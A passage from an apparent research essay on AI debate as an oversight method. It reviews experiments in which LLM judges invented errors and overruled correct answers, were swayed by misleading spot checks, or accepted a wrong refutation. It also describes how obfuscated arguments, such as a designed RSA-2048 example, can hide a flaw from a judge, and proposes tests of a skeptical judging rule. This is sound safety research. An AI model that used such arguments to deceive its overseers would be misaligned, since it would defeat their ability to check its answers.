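The closest thing to a test of a skeptical rule is an experiment with the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to work through an example before deciding. Elasky and colleagues noticed that the smaller Qwen judge sometimes invented an error and overruled two debaters who had correctly agreed. In one case, it claimed that a program would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line just above prevented this, and the program had passed all ten tests.

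When the researchers removed these instructions, the judge's average F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in the format without a critic. In debates, it rose only from 0.83 to 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger Qwen judge performed about the same, and gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it gave more verdicts in an unreadable format.

This is weak evidence about base-rate rejection. The researchers removed four instructions at once, and one of them was to lean towards accepting an answer when in doubt. Another required the judge to have a concrete failing input before it could call an answer wrong, which may have encouraged it to make one up. A judge using base rates could reject an argument without claiming to have found an error, so it might avoid this mistake.

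Letting a judge check a few facts can also make its verdicts worse. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, with three debates per question. Only the debaters had a page-long description of the world, but the judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

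| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from checks that wrongly counted against the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment and no dispute, but the checking model answered no. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater's whole argument.

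A few successful spot checks should barely change a judge's opinion of a long argument, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but these judges gave them too much weight. When the larger judge could make 20 checks, the dishonest debater won none of 39 debates. Even if the debates were independent, that result is consistent with a true win rate of up to about 7%, so it doesn't show that more checking solves the problem.

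A judge may also accept a refutation that is wrong. In one of the debates that Arcadia Alignment published, a program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. The critic tested the formula on a network with a center and two endpoints, starting from the center. The critic said that the right answer was 4 and that the formula gave 6. The judge then gave the program no chance of being correct. The right answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first endpoint and then four on average to reach the other. Since the program was in fact wrong, someone who looked only at the verdict would have counted this as a success and missed the error in the critic's proof.

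### Why these tasks may not contain obfuscated arguments

In most of these experiments, wrong answers came from ordinary mistakes, and the researchers didn't check whether an error was too hard for either debater to locate. The tasks also make refutation easy, because one failing input shows that a program is wrong, however long the argument for it, and one wrong cell rules out a puzzle solution. In the invented worlds, the larger judge picked the honest debater 98% of the time without any checks, so the dishonest arguments can't have been very hard to see through.

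Kenton and colleagues did tell the proposer to give wrong answers in some runs, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problems correctly was an easier way to win. That is encouraging for debate on problems the model can solve, but it also means the runs produced few skilled defenses of false answers. Elasky and colleagues say the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format. The one test of prover-estimator debate with trained models included no planted hidden flaws either.

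Geoffrey Irving made a similar criticism in a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's prover-estimator post. He wrote that later experiments on supervising AI, whether or not they used debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that researchers had therefore studied it too little. He hoped to see more experiments with people and more datasets designed to contain obfuscated arguments. The 2026 experiments don't fill that gap.

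Sample size is part of the difficulty. If one debate in 50 contained an obfuscated argument, an experiment with 300 debates would include about six. Even if the judge accepted all six, its overall error rate would rise by at most two percentage points. Barnes replied that she would prefer to have well-trained human judges engage deeply with each debate, and to ask whether they reach the correct answer very reliably. An experiment that only has to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

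### A test of the rule

A direct test needs sound arguments for correct answers and obfuscated arguments for incorrect ones, matched in length, number of subclaims and style. Otherwise, a judge might do well just by noticing that the bad arguments are longer. The designer could build both kinds from physics problems and engineering calculations with known answers, using the methods Barnes and Christiano described for the obfuscated ones. Before including an argument, the designer should have strong opponents attack it several times. If they regularly find the error in a supposedly obfuscated argument, it is an ordinary wrong argument and belongs in a separate group.

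Arguments like the dishonest one about RSA-2048 would make a useful control. A designer who multiplies two secret primes knows where the factors are, and can write one argument in which every range the debater calls empty is empty and another in which exactly one of those ranges contains a factor. The two have the same form and length, and nobody who doesn't know the primes can tell which is sound. Every judge should therefore score a J of about zero on these pairs. A clearly higher score would mean that something in the test materials revealed the answers.

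The designer should give the same debates to three judges with different instructions. The first is told to accept any argument that the opponent has not refuted, the second is given a base rate and the rejection rule, and the third is told only to distrust long arguments. The designer should also vary the true base rate. If 20% of the arguments are sound in one batch and 80% in another, a judge that uses the rate properly should reject far more unrefuted arguments in the first batch. If it rejects equally many in both, it is responding to the skeptical tone of the instructions, not to the base rate.

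The designer should also record each judge's answer before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that without this baseline, accuracy after a debate may reflect what the judge already knew. It also reports that less confident judges benefit more from debate.

To estimate a false rejection rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the designer needs

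n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

sound arguments for correct answers. This is the number for one level of complexity. A test with three levels, such as 30, 100 and 400 steps, would need about 1,150 sound arguments. The same number of obfuscated arguments would measure false acceptances, though less precisely if the rate is closer to 50%, where the margin is 5 points.

These figures assume independent cases. If the designer holds three debates on each question and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of debates doubles to 768, spread over 256 questions. Finding more questions is usually better than repeating the same ones.

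The designer's labels for which answers are correct also have to be right. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, an automated check flagged problems in 57% of them, such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. Suppose 5% of the answers labeled correct are actually wrong, and the judge rejects 90% of those. If the judge rejects 10% of the answers that really are correct, its false rejection rate would appear to be 14%.

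The most important measurements come after the debaters have trained against the rule. In the July runs, the judge seemed to perform well until the critic discovered harsh attacks, so a test on untrained debaters would have missed the problem. The designer should train one set of debaters with the rule and another without it, for the same number of steps. The designer can check whether the debaters have stopped adapting by matching each one against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, as Kenton and colleagues did. The designer should then test the judges on new debates about questions with known answers, with the trained debaters writing their own arguments.

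A preliminary test could select the most persuasive arguments from a large sample, as Arcadia Alignment did. If the rule fails when the dishonest debater picks the best of 50 arguments, there is no need to train debaters. Passing would be less informative, because this method can't find strategies that the untrained model never produces.

### Results that should lead a designer to drop the rule

The designer should decide in advance how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. Suppose 70% of answers are correct and, before training, the rule lowers the false acceptance rate from 60% to 20% of incorrect answers but raises the false rejection rate from 10% to 35% of correct ones. Per 100 answers, the rule prevents 12 false acceptances and causes 17.5 false rejections. It is worth using only if a false acceptance is at least about 1.5 times as bad as a false rejection.

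Suppose that after training, the false acceptance rate has risen to 55% with the rule but is still 60% without it, and false rejections are unchanged. The rule now prevents only 1.5 false acceptances per 100 answers, so a false acceptance would have to be almost 12 times as bad as a false rejection to justify it. If it is less bad than that, the designer should drop the rule, however well it did before training. When two rates are each accurate to within 3 points, the difference between them is accurate only to within about 4, so small changes may be measurement error.

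If the judge rejects sound and obfuscated arguments of the same length equally often, the rule isn't separating them, and a simple length limit would give the same verdicts. The designer should then use base-rate rejection only if refusing every argument of that length is acceptable. The designer should also drop the rule if the judge's verdicts don't respond to changes in the base rate, since measuring the rate would then serve no purpose.

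Another reason to drop the rule would be that critics increasingly defeat sound arguments without identifying a faulty step. Average accuracy might not show this, because the proposer's solutions can keep improving, as they did in July. The designer should look separately at questions whose correct answers need long arguments. If the model trained with the rule answers fewer of these correctly than the model trained without it, the rule is training the model to favor answers that are easy to defend, even if overall accuracy has risen.
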